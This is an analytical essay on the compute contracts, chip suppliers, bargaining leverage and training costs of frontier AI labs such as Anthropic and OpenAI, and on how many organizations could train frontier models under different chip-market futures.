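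The contracts may also keep labs on shortage terms for many years. If chips became plentiful in 2029, a lab without a contract could move from 25 to 75 in the example, but Anthropic would still owe Amazon the minimum until 2036. Anthropic might get more computing power for the money if the contract lets prices fall, but the price terms are not public.

SpaceXAI is the most flexible of the four suppliers and the least secure. Anthropic expects all the capacity to be running in December 2026, when its payments to SpaceXAI will reach about $3.1 billion a month. That is about $37 billion a year, more than the three cloud minimums combined, which average roughly $34 billion a year. But either company can cancel on 90 days' notice, and SpaceXAI has its own models to train. As long as GPUs are scarce, SpaceXAI could threaten to take them back unless Anthropic pays more. Once they are plentiful,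 Anthropic could threaten to leave unless SpaceXAI lowers its price. That would be a serious threat, since the contract's yearly value equals 63% of SpaceX's revenue, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing power in the third quarter of 2026, at prices significantly above those in its multi-year contracts, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Anthropic does not disclose how much higher the prices were. If they were 25% higher, it paid an extra $1 billion that quarter. Anthropic was short of computing power even though it used four kinds of chip, but it might have paid even more with only one.

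### What Anthropic's total commitments include

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $542 billion to $900.9 billion because they cover different dates and different kinds of promise.

| Total | Date in 2026 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $542–567 billion | October 26 | $417 billion in computing deals, plus $125–150 billion in TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031 |
| $895.4 billion | November 2 | Purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after September 30 |
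| $900.9 billion | November 10 | The same, updated |

Forlini dates the lowest total, $417 billion, to the end of 2025, but it must include many later deals. According to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases that had not yet started came to only about $105 billion at the end of 2025. By the end of June 2026, the purchase commitments alone were about $266 billion, and deals after June added about $245 billion.

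The newest total, $900.9 billion, includes an estimated $451.2 billion for leases Anthropic had signed that had not started by the end of September. It seems to leave out the $125–150 billion in future TPU capacity, because the final amount depends on how much suppliers deliver and at what price. With that capacity, the total would pass $1 trillion.

Some of the money may never be paid. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the November 2 total depends on conditions or carries a right to terminate. The payments are also spread over many years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives $70.7 billion for the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. If the second figure includes the first, Anthropic will owe an average of about $117 billion a year from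 October 2027 through 2030. Its annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $68 billion.

### The suppliers' stakes in Anthropic

Google and Amazon finance part of what Anthropic later pays them. Google bought about $10 billion of nonvoting Anthropic shares under an agreement signed in March 2026 and offered to invest up to $20 billion more until December 2030, Zinner reports. To get the additional money, Anthropic has to meet conditions in certain computing contracts with other companies and reach revenue targets. Google can defer the part tied to revenue if Anthropic misses a target, so Anthropic is least certain to receive that part when demand falls and it most needs the money.

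Amazon bought about $5 billion of the same shares in April and offered up to $15 billion more. Anthropic gets the additional money in $5 billion installments as it reaches milestones for computing capacity under its contracts with Amazon. Reaching those milestones presumably requires Amazon to deliver the capacity on time, so Amazon has some influence over when it has to pay.

The agreements limit Amazon's stake in Anthropic to 12% and Google's to 14.99%, but each investor can waive its own limit. The limits therefore protect Anthropic less than the shares' lack of voting rights does. Amazon still holds $6.2 billion in old interest-free loans to Anthropic because converting them into shares would have taken its stake above 12%. It can collect the loans by paying Anthropic less under some of their commercial agreements.

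These stakes do little to stop a supplier from asking for a high price. If Amazon owned 12% of Anthropic and charged it an extra $1 billion, Amazon would lose about $120 million through its shares and keep the other $880 million. Amazon would lose far more if Anthropic were seriously harmed. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Amazon values its notes and shares in Anthropic at $238.7 billion. A 10% fall in that value would cost Amazon nearly $24 billion, which is more than two years of Anthropic's average minimum payments to Amazon.

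Microsoft and Nvidia also have stakes in Anthropic. They agreed in late 2025 to invest up to $5 billion and $10 billion respectively, according to *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026). Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Claude to their own cloud customers. Rijo reports that Anthropic pays them fees on nearly half of its sales, so it could also lose customers in a dispute over chips. The cloud companies would lose those fees and a product their customers want.

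### OpenAI's suppliers

OpenAI once depended much more on Microsoft than Anthropic has on any supplier. In October 2025 Microsoft agreed to give up its right to be offered OpenAI's new computing contracts first, and OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Azure services. *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Microsoft had also given up exclusive access to OpenAI's models and products.

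Microsoft gained alternatives as well. The new terms leave it free to compete directly with OpenAI, according to Sweezy (2026) in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*. If both outside options rise from 0 to 30 in Nash's model, each side still gets 50 but would lose only 20 in a breakup, rather than 50. OpenAI may therefore have become less dependent on Microsoft without getting a better price.

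The $250 billion promise still stands, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026). AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) counts $730.4 billion in signed computing contracts for OpenAI:

- about $300 billion with Oracle
- $250 billion with Microsoft
- about $138 billion with Amazon, which is what remains of Amazon's $248 billion from the two labs after subtracting Anthropic's minimum
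- $42.4 billion with CoreWeave and Cerebras, a company whose very large chips run models unusually fast

The Amazon commitment includes gigawatts of Trainium, so OpenAI now has to keep its software working on a second family of chips. Amazon has also invested $50 billion in OpenAI and owns about 5% of it, according to an August headline on Wallstreetcn. Because Amazon has stakes in both independent labs, it has less reason to favor one over the other.

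Separately from these cloud contracts, OpenAI has made agreements with chip designers, including roughly 12 gigawatts of commitments to Nvidia. In October 2025, it also agreed to install up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, and AMD granted it the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for a cent each. OpenAI can buy more of these shares as the chips are installed and AMD's share price rises.

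AMD's deal with OpenAI is some of the best evidence for B3. AMD needed a leading lab to show that its GPUs could do frontier work, so it had poor alternatives to a deal and offered OpenAI a stake in the company. But AMD's GPUs are merchant chips, which are sold to many buyers. Custom chips probably helped OpenAI only by giving it more alternatives to AMD.

### Comparing the two labs

AIStockWire's figures allow a rough comparison, since they leave out data center leases for both labs. They count some contracts at the maximum a lab could spend.

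| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Signed computing contracts | $730.4 billion | $671.5 billion |
| Multiple of yearly revenue | About 15 | About 10 |
| Non-cancelable | None disclosed | $441.7 billion |
| Partly cancelable | $42.4 billion | $218 billion |
| No disclosed cancellation terms, or other | $688 billion | About $12 billion |

The multiples use Anthropic's third-quarter revenue and the figure of nearly $50 billion a year that OpenAI reportedly gave investors for the end of September. Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in its revenue and OpenAI doesn't, as Cape Fear Advisors point out, so the real gap is smaller. The cancellation terms don't show that OpenAI is freer to leave, because only Anthropic has had to describe its contracts, which it did in order to sell shares to the public.

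OpenAI has promised three quarters of its spending to Oracle and Microsoft. Anthropic's largest supplier is Broadcom, which leases it TPUs. Rijo puts those leases at $161.2 billion, about a quarter of Anthropic's contracts. By that measure, Anthropic is less dependent on its largest supplier than OpenAI is.

The comparison changes when we look at chip designs. Google's minimum and the Broadcom leases total about $282 billion, half the value of Anthropic's five largest commitments, and most of that money pays for TPUs. 鲍 cites market estimates that TPUs in Google's cloud have long supplied more than half of Anthropic's computing power. OpenAI relies about as heavily on Nvidia's GPUs, but it can rent them from almost any cloud.

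OpenAI and Anthropic both buy a great deal of computing power from companies that also develop models. Microsoft and Amazon account for 53% of OpenAI's contracts, and most of the rest are with Oracle, which has no frontier lab. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceXAI account for about 59% of Anthropic's contracts, not counting the TPUs from Broadcom.

On balance, Anthropic has better alternatives than OpenAI in its next contract negotiation, because it already runs large workloads on three companies' chips. It also depends more on Google, which could slow its growth by supplying it with fewer of the next TPUs. OpenAI depends more on Nvidia and on Oracle's ability to finance and build what it has promised.

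### Chips that the labs design

OpenAI is further along than Anthropic with a chip of its own. It developed Jalapeño with Broadcom to serve models to users, not to train them. The two companies agreed to install 10 gigawatts of chips, starting in the second half of 2026 and finishing by the end of 2029. Even if they kept to that schedule, most of the chips would arrive in 2027 or later.

Anthropic confirmed in August 2026 that it was forming a chip design team. To build the team, it reportedly hired Amir Salek, who started Google's custom chip business in 2013 and led the first seven generations of the TPU. Anthropic also plans to work with Samsung on designing hardware and models together. Its main aim seems to be to serve its models faster and more cheaply. It has given no date for a chip, but new designs usually take two or three years to reach volume production, so its own chip is unlikely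 to matter much before 2029.

It makes sense for a lab designing its own chips to start with serving. A lab runs the same few models billions of times, so it can build a chip around them and recover the fixed cost quickly. This improves the lab's alternatives to its suppliers for serving and frees other chips for training, but the lab still needs TPUs, Trainium or GPUs for its largest training runs.

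A lab's own chip also creates a new dependence. OpenAI, for example, needs Broadcom to get its Jalapeño chip made. Anthropic is also trying a newer supplier, the British chip startup Fractile, but its first order of about $250 million is tiny compared with its other commitments.

Anthropic's existing contracts reduce the value of designing its own chip. Its minimum payments to Amazon average $11 billion a year until 2036. If it moved enough work to its own chip to fall below the minimum, it would still have to pay Amazon the difference, so the chip would save it nothing on that work. The chip is worth most if Anthropic keeps growing and can use it for additional work.

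Anthropic has kept more freedom to choose chips for its newer data centers. Its stated strategy, according to Global Data Center Hub, is to secure buildings early and commit to most of the chips later. Once a building has power, Anthropic can ask several suppliers for offers before choosing the chips, and by 2029 its own team could be one of those suppliers. A lab that rents a finished cluster has to accept whichever chips the cloud company has installed.

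A lab's plan to build its own chip can improve its terms with suppliers before the chip exists, but only in contracts that cover years when the chip could be available. If Anthropic may have a chip in 2029, that gives Amazon little reason to lower its price for 2027. Amazon has more reason to offer good terms for 2030, or to ask now for a long minimum purchase commitment, before Anthropic's alternative improves.

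### How much the suppliers depend on the labs

OpenAI and Anthropic account for 89% of the $1.57 trillion in signed computing contracts that AIStockWire tracks. Some of their suppliers would struggle to replace them as customers.

| Supplier | Lab | Approximate size of the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | OpenAI | 45% of a $664 billion backlog |
| Amazon's cloud | Both | 43% of a $578 billion backlog |
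| Microsoft | OpenAI | 11% of revenue in the September 2026 quarter |
| Google Cloud | Anthropic | 13% of revenue, from the average yearly minimum |
| Akamai | Anthropic | 39% of revenue |
| Nscale | Anthropic | 23 times revenue |

A backlog is the value of what customers have ordered but not yet received. The first two shares are upper estimates because they are based on the assumption that the whole of each contract is still in the backlog. Oracle's total comes from *Oracle booked $664 billion in future business* (Mark, 2026), which also reports that Oracle expects only 13% of that backlog to become revenue within a year. The figures for Akamai and Nscale, two smaller cloud companies, come from Cape Fear Advisors. Nscale's contract is 23 times its revenue because most of what it has sold to Anthropic does not exist yet.

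Microsoft's AI business relies on OpenAI more than OpenAI's share of Microsoft's total revenue suggests. About 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue comes from OpenAI, according to an analysis in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026). *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the September quarter, compared with $24.1 billion in the whole fiscal year that ended in June (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*).

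Investors seem to watch the labs' finances closely for this reason. On October 8, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's revenue was lower than investors had thought. According to Cape Fear Advisors, CoreWeave's shares fell 8% that day, Oracle's 6%, and AMD's and Broadcom's 5% each. Other news may have contributed to the declines.

This dependence gives the labs less bargaining power than the table suggests. In a shortage, Amazon could rent Anthropic's chips to someone else. If demand fell, Amazon couldn't easily do that, but Anthropic would still owe the minimum. A lab could then get better terms mainly by showing that it might not be able to pay. Suppose a lab owes 100 for capacity that the supplier could rent to others for only 50, and the lab can afford 70. Both gain if the supplier accepts between 50 and 70, and Nash's rule gives 60. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and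 short-term investments at the end of September, so for now it could not credibly claim that it might be unable to pay.

### Who loses if demand falls

The labs would take the first losses. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use, and that many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had firm commitments from customers for about $10.8 billion in future business, but it has promised its suppliers hundreds of billions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of growth, so that it could still pay if demand disappointed. Anthropic's commitments to suppliers have since grown many times over.

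Anthropic's shareholders, who include Amazon and Google, would bear these losses. Amazon could lose more on its stake than on the contract, because it would still have the chips and could use them itself or rent them out at a low price.

If a lab stopped paying, its suppliers and their lenders would take the next losses. Capefearadvisors found that Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of the roughly $35 billion in debt behind one group of TPUs that Anthropic leases. The companies that build power plants and data centers could be worse off. Global Data Center Hub notes that Anthropic's chip leases run for five years while some of its power contracts run for 20, and that a gas plant built for its data centers has no other obvious customer.

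Large chip owners can survive such a loss more easily than other suppliers. Microsoft and Oracle have promised OpenAI capacity worth similar amounts, but only Oracle's credit rating fell in July 2026 (Bawa, 2026, *Microsoft's OpenAI exposure matches Oracle's. Only Oracle got downgraded*). Microsoft has large profits from other businesses and could use idle chips for its own products. A collapse in demand could therefore drive out some suppliers without their own AI labs, such as Oracle or the neoclouds, and leave the surviving labs more dependent on suppliers that compete with them.

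## Which organizations can train frontier models

A chip owner that outlasts its customers can take over their market only if it trains models as good as theirs. Training such models takes more than chips, and some companies that design their own chips have had less success with their models than labs that rent chips.

### What frontier training requires

A training run splits the work across many thousands of chips, which exchange results after nearly every step. A lab therefore needs a large cluster with fast links between the machines, not just many chips in scattered places. The table lists the five largest known AI data centers by computing power in November 2026, as estimated by Epoch AI.

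| Data center | Owner | Users | H100-equivalents | Power of the equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW |

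A site's total capacity is an upper limit on the size of a single cluster, because the buildings on a site are not always networked together. According to Epoch AI, which also lists the sites' users, the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A site with a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build, so a lab that wants one sooner has to rent.

The largest training run with a published estimate, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to Epoch AI. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a formula that turns such a number into a cost:

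cost = C/(f · u · 3,600) · p.

C is the number of operations, f is the chip's peak operations per second, u is the fraction of that peak the run achieves, and p is the price of a chip-hour. An H100 has a peak of about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. If Grok 4's run achieved a third of that, it needed about 420 million chip-hours. That is nearly six months on 100,000 H100s, but 12 days on a cluster the size of Colossus 2. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the run would cost between $630 million and $1.3 billion.

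*The price of the frontier*, Poleg's chart of Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, puts the cost of the most expensive training run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times that of GPT-4. The highest cost is probably greater, because the estimates cover only some models and count only hardware wear and energy. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) forecast that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, which only the best-funded organizations could afford. That forecast was based on costs growing 2.4-fold per year, but they have since risen faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* now puts the growth in costs at 3.5-fold per year and the growth in training compute at 5-fold.

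Labs cannot keep up with the growth in training compute by making each run longer. Longer runs have provided about a third of that growth since 2018, but a run that starts later with better chips and methods can overtake one that takes too long. Epoch AI expects that developers may instead use more chips or spread a run across several clusters.

The final run is also a small part of the bill. Labs first have to find out what works, through experiments at different scales, synthetic data and models they never release. Denain and Wu compared three companies:

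| Company | Research and training compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

These shares measure spending rather than computation, and experiments often leave chips idle. But a lab has to pay for idle chips too, so a few weeks' access to a large cluster would not make an organization a frontier lab.

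OpenAI's budget gives a rough idea of what frontier training now costs. The company planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, and research and training took about half of its computing in 2025. If that share is unchanged and final training runs still account for 9.6% of it, the final runs for 2026 would cost about $2.4 billion and preparing for them would cost more than $22 billion.

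### Google

Google trains Gemini on its own TPUs, so it comes closest to the case argument A describes, in which the chip's designer is also a leading lab. But Google spreads its chips over many places, and none of its sites is in the table. Its sites in Omaha, Papillion and Lincoln, Nebraska, and nearby Council Bluffs, Iowa, together had about 440,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026, while Amazon's Indiana campus alone had about 690,000. Google would have to link several sites to train on a cluster of that size.

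Google could almost certainly train a frontier model without TPUs. It has the money and already buys many GPUs, though the same training would cost more. It also rents computing power from SpaceX, so designing the most widely used custom chip has not given it all the capacity it wants.

Google's custom chip has not put it clearly ahead. In May 2026, Epoch AI judged that Google DeepMind trailed OpenAI and Anthropic in coding with agents. The chip design gives Google an advantage in cost and supply, but it is neither strictly necessary nor enough to lead.

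### Amazon, Microsoft and Meta

Designing a successful AI chip is not enough to give a company a leading model. Amazon has such a chip and one of the world's largest clusters of it, but Anthropic uses that cluster, and Amazon has no leading model of its own. Epoch AI describes Amazon's and Microsoft's own large models as less mature than Google's or Meta's.

The chips these companies install are better known than the chips that trained their latest models. Amazon deploys Trainium, while Microsoft and Meta mainly use Nvidia's GPUs, but a single data center can be used for experiments, training and running models for users. Meta is the exception, since it is known to train on Nvidia hardware. Microsoft's largest sites are full of GPUs that it shares with OpenAI. There is no good evidence that Microsoft has used its Maia chips, or Meta its MTIA chips, to help train a frontier model.

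Meta could still be among the leaders in scale. It has sole use of Prometheus, and its Hyperion site in Louisiana should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, two and a half times the current size of Colossus 2. Meta can build at this scale because it has money, electricity and Nvidia's chips, and its training clusters would look much the same if it had never designed its own MTIA chips.

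Amazon and Microsoft have also chosen to rent out capacity they could have used for their own models. Renting has been profitable, but they could reverse that choice. A company with its own chips, a cluster and plenty of cash could become a frontier lab faster than one that lacks all three, if it can also hire the researchers.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

The top-ranked models are the best evidence that a lab does not need to design chips to train a frontier model. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Both companies reached the frontier on rented hardware, and OpenAI did so long before it designed a chip.

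OpenAI or Anthropic uses four of the five data centers in the table, but SpaceX, Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft own them. Two of these owners do not have an AI chip of their own in use, so a lab does not need to rent from a company that designs chips.

A lab can do without its own chip design more easily than it can do without access to other companies' chips. Anthropic, for example, has relied on Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs as it has grown. If Amazon and Google had kept those chips to themselves from the start, Anthropic would have had to compete for GPUs with every other buyer. It might have managed, as OpenAI did, but it would probably have grown more slowly.

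### SpaceX

SpaceX owns a frontier-sized fleet of merchant chips. Its two Colossus sites run on Nvidia's GPUs and have about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, roughly what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026) gives the total power of SpaceX's computing equipment at the end of September.

In the first quarter of 2026, SpaceX spent $7.72 billion on AI equipment and buildings, three quarters of its capital spending, and its AI business lost $2.5 billion, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*. By the third quarter, AI revenue had reached $7.6 billion and SpaceX reported its first operating profit as a public company, according to Gerut's *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026). Leases of computing power, Grok, and the coding tool Cursor, which SpaceX had bought, contributed to these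 results.

*SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX now gets more than half of its revenue from renting computing power to those two companies. Elon Musk has warned engineers that they could lose their jobs for wasting GPUs, and that renting out the chips might be more profitable than developing new AI. SpaceX therefore faces the same choice as Google between using chips for its own lab and renting them to customers, even though it bought its chips from Nvidia.

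SpaceX also wants its own supply of chips. It and Tesla plan to invest $16.8 billion in Terafab, a chip factory in Grimes County, Texas, which would supply Tesla's robots and SpaceX's planned data centers in orbit (Kachru, 2026, *Elon Musk's Vision*). Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX admits it can't find enough chips for orbital AI* reports that Terafab would make chips only for Musk's companies, so these would be captive chips.

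A working factory would let SpaceX make its own chips, while Google and Amazon still have to wait for space on TSMC's production lines. But SpaceX warned investors that the project might not succeed, and $16.8 billion is less than half the cost of one gigawatt of finished data center. In October, Musk confirmed that SpaceX was discussing Terafab with TSMC, according to DCD's *Elon Musk confirms TeraFab discussions between SpaceX and TSMC*. If TSMC runs the factory, SpaceX will have secured production capacity but will still depend on TSMC. SpaceX will train on GPUs for the next few years.

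### Smaller labs and public bodies

Smaller labs can in principle rent TPUs, Trainium chips and GPUs, as Anthropic does, but larger customers have already reserved much of the supply.

Money is the larger obstacle. Apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, every company that mainly develops models was earning less than $1 billion a year in late 2025, including xAI (before SpaceX absorbed it) and the French lab Mistral, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*. At $2 per chip-hour, MiniMax could rent about 8,000 H100s for a year with the $141 million it spent on research and training. OpenAI could have rented about 285,000 with its $5 billion in 2024.

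A lab behind the frontier can skip some experiments by reading the leaders' papers, studying their models or training on text that those models produce. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's report that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. MiniMax spent a larger share on final runs than OpenAI, as one would expect of a follower, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. Copying can help a small lab stay a short distance behind the leaders, but it cannot replace experiments that nobody has run yet.

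The gap is even wider for universities. A university that spent a whole $10 million grant on TPUs at Google's listed price of $2.70 per chip-hour would get about 420 chips for a year. Even if each chip did as much work as an H100, they would provide less than 1% of the computing used to train Grok 4. Such a cluster is useful for studying models or training small ones. Cheaper custom chips would make it larger, but not by the factor of more than 100 needed to match Grok 4's training.

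Governments could afford a frontier cluster, but few have built one. Companies own most of the 500 large AI systems that Epoch AI studied, according to ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?*. Governments have more influence as regulators, because they control permits, electricity connections and exports. A government that wanted to train its own model could order GPUs from Nvidia or TPU systems from Google, but it would have to wait for delivery like other buyers.

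### Chinese developers

The US export controls on Nvidia's chips would presumably apply to advanced TPUs and Trainium chips too, so a freer market in custom chips would not by itself give China access to them.

Chinese developers will probably keep training on Western chips when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. They can train without Western chips, but it costs more. The Chinese delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a model with a trillion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim.

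Huawei is the clearest example that designing chips is not enough to train frontier models. It designs its own Ascend accelerators and runs a data center full of them in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. The site cost $6.4 billion and provides about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is about an eighteenth of the computing power of the Colossus 2 data center. Horinger delivers about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt of equipment, compared with nearly 1,200 at Colossus 2.

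Huawei also can't make enough chips. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026. Epoch AI expects that gap to narrow to 11 times in 2028, but by then Nvidia should get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its total output of computing power would be about 100 times Huawei's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that 3 million imported H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could provide until 2028 or 2029.

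Chinese firms also have less revenue to spend. The six leading ones earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to a report by Cheryl Wu and Anson Ho summarized in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Their models are still not far behind, so an organization can train a good model with far fewer resources than the leaders have. It is less clear whether it can keep training models at the frontier every year.

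### How much room the labs have to grow

Frontier labs probably do not use most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the capacity in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30%, and the total was still below half with the labs at Google and Meta included. The rest went to uses such as recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, image and video generation, and biology.

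A lab's computing power can grow faster than the world's chip supply as long as the lab can take over capacity from other uses. Anthropic took over capacity this way when it rented Colossus 1 from SpaceX.

Simple arithmetic shows how long this can go on. If the labs' capacity grows by a factor of a each year and the world's by a factor of b, a starting share S₀ becomes

S = S₀ · (a/b)ᵗ

after t years. Epoch AI's example starts with OpenAI and Anthropic at 20% and has them grow 4-fold a year while the world grows 3-fold. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% in just under five. But Epoch AI's newer figure for growth in chip sales is 2.5-fold a year. If total capacity grows at that rate too, the two labs reach 80% in about three years.

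Labs trying to take over more of the world's computing capacity will probably run into trouble well before they reach 80%. Cloud companies have promised much of the remaining capacity to other customers under long contracts. Google will not readily give up the TPUs that run Search, and Meta does not rent out its MTIA chips. As chips that their designers control make up more of the world's capacity, a lab can take over less of it without those companies' consent.

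Once no spare capacity is left, the labs can grow only as fast as total chip production, unless chip owners reassign capacity to them from other users. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining 4-fold growth would then require capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers that feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Without that speedup, the owners will decide which lab keeps growing, and Google's priority for its own lab would then hurt the labs that rent from it most.

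### Two futures with the same custom share

The share of computing capacity that comes from custom chips does not by itself determine how many organizations can train frontier models. Suppose the world has 100 units of capacity, 60 from custom chips and 40 from GPUs, and the four companies that design the custom chips own half of the GPU capacity. Those companies hold 80 units if they keep all their custom chips, but 50 if they sell half of them to outsiders.

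Suppose also that a frontier program, including its experiments and its users, needs 10 units, close to OpenAI's share of operating capacity at the end of 2025. Let G be the capacity that outsiders can get without a designer's consent, n the capacity a program needs, and K the number of outside organizations that can pay for one. The number of independent programs is at most

N = the smaller of G/n and K.

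| | Captive chips | Chips widely sold |
|---|---|---|
| Custom chips owned by designers | 60 | 30 |
| Custom chips owned by others | 0 | 30 |
| GPUs owned by designers | 20 | 20 |
| GPUs owned by others | 20 | 20 |
| Room for outside programs (G/n) | 2 | 5 |
| Outside programs if six can pay | 2 | 5 |
| Outside programs if three can pay | 2 | 3 |
| Outside programs if one can pay | 1 | 1 |

These limits are generous because they leave no computing power for anyone else. In the captive future, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta can all train frontier models if they want to. SpaceX can take one of the two outside places with the GPUs it owns. OpenAI and Anthropic can keep training on rented chips while their contracts last, but after that one of them might need a chip designer's permission to stay at the frontier. A newcomer would have to outbid them for GPUs or rent chips from a designer.

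If the chips are widely sold, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX could all train frontier models, and so could two more organizations. A newcomer could buy TPUs or rent them from a cloud company that has no competing model of its own. The designers would still control the next generation of chips, so these developers would stay independent only as long as the designers kept selling. Universities and most smaller labs can't afford a frontier training program whether or not the chips are widely sold, and Chinese developers depend on export rules in both cases.

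### What capital does without the chips

In the last row of the table, selling more chips makes no difference because only one outsider can pay. The costs suggest that few can. A gigawatt data center costs about $38 billion up front. In Epoch AI's model of a site with Nvidia hardware, the annual cost is about $8.5 billion, including operating costs, interest, and the upfront cost spread over the life of the equipment. A lab with 1.9 gigawatts, as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, would need about $72 billion to build that capacity, or at least $16 billion a year to rent it.

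Cheaper chips would lower only part of the yearly cost, because servers account for about 60% of it. If custom chips made the servers 40% cheaper for the same work, the total would fall by 24%, from $16 billion to about $12 billion. The saving would be large for OpenAI, but the remaining cost would still be at least 12 times the yearly revenue of any of the smaller labs in late 2025.

A lab does not need to have all this money itself. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building program that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for TPUs and $15.2 billion for five data centers. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit for frontier labs. This conclusion is sound for Anthropic, which has raised $141 billion from investors according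 to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), but it does not apply to a lab that has raised a hundredth as much.

The loans also show that capital and chips are not fully separate. Lenders charged 5.75% on the largest part of the TPU debt, which Broadcom backs, and 8.5% on a part it does not back. Some of that difference may reflect the fact that the unbacked lenders are repaid later if Anthropic defaults, so Broadcom's backing lowers the rate by at most 2.75 percentage points. On $24 billion, that is up to $660 million a year. Chip suppliers can therefore raise K by backing a lab's debt, and they choose which labs to help.

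The amount of computing power a frontier program needs may matter more than either chips or credit. If leading programs grow 4-fold a year while the world's capacity grows 2.5-fold, the 10 units a program needs in the example become 16 after one year and nearly 26 after two, relative to world capacity. The number of outside programs that could fit then falls from five to about two in the future where chips are widely sold. In the captive future it falls from two to less than one, so no outsider could match the leaders without renting from a chip designer.
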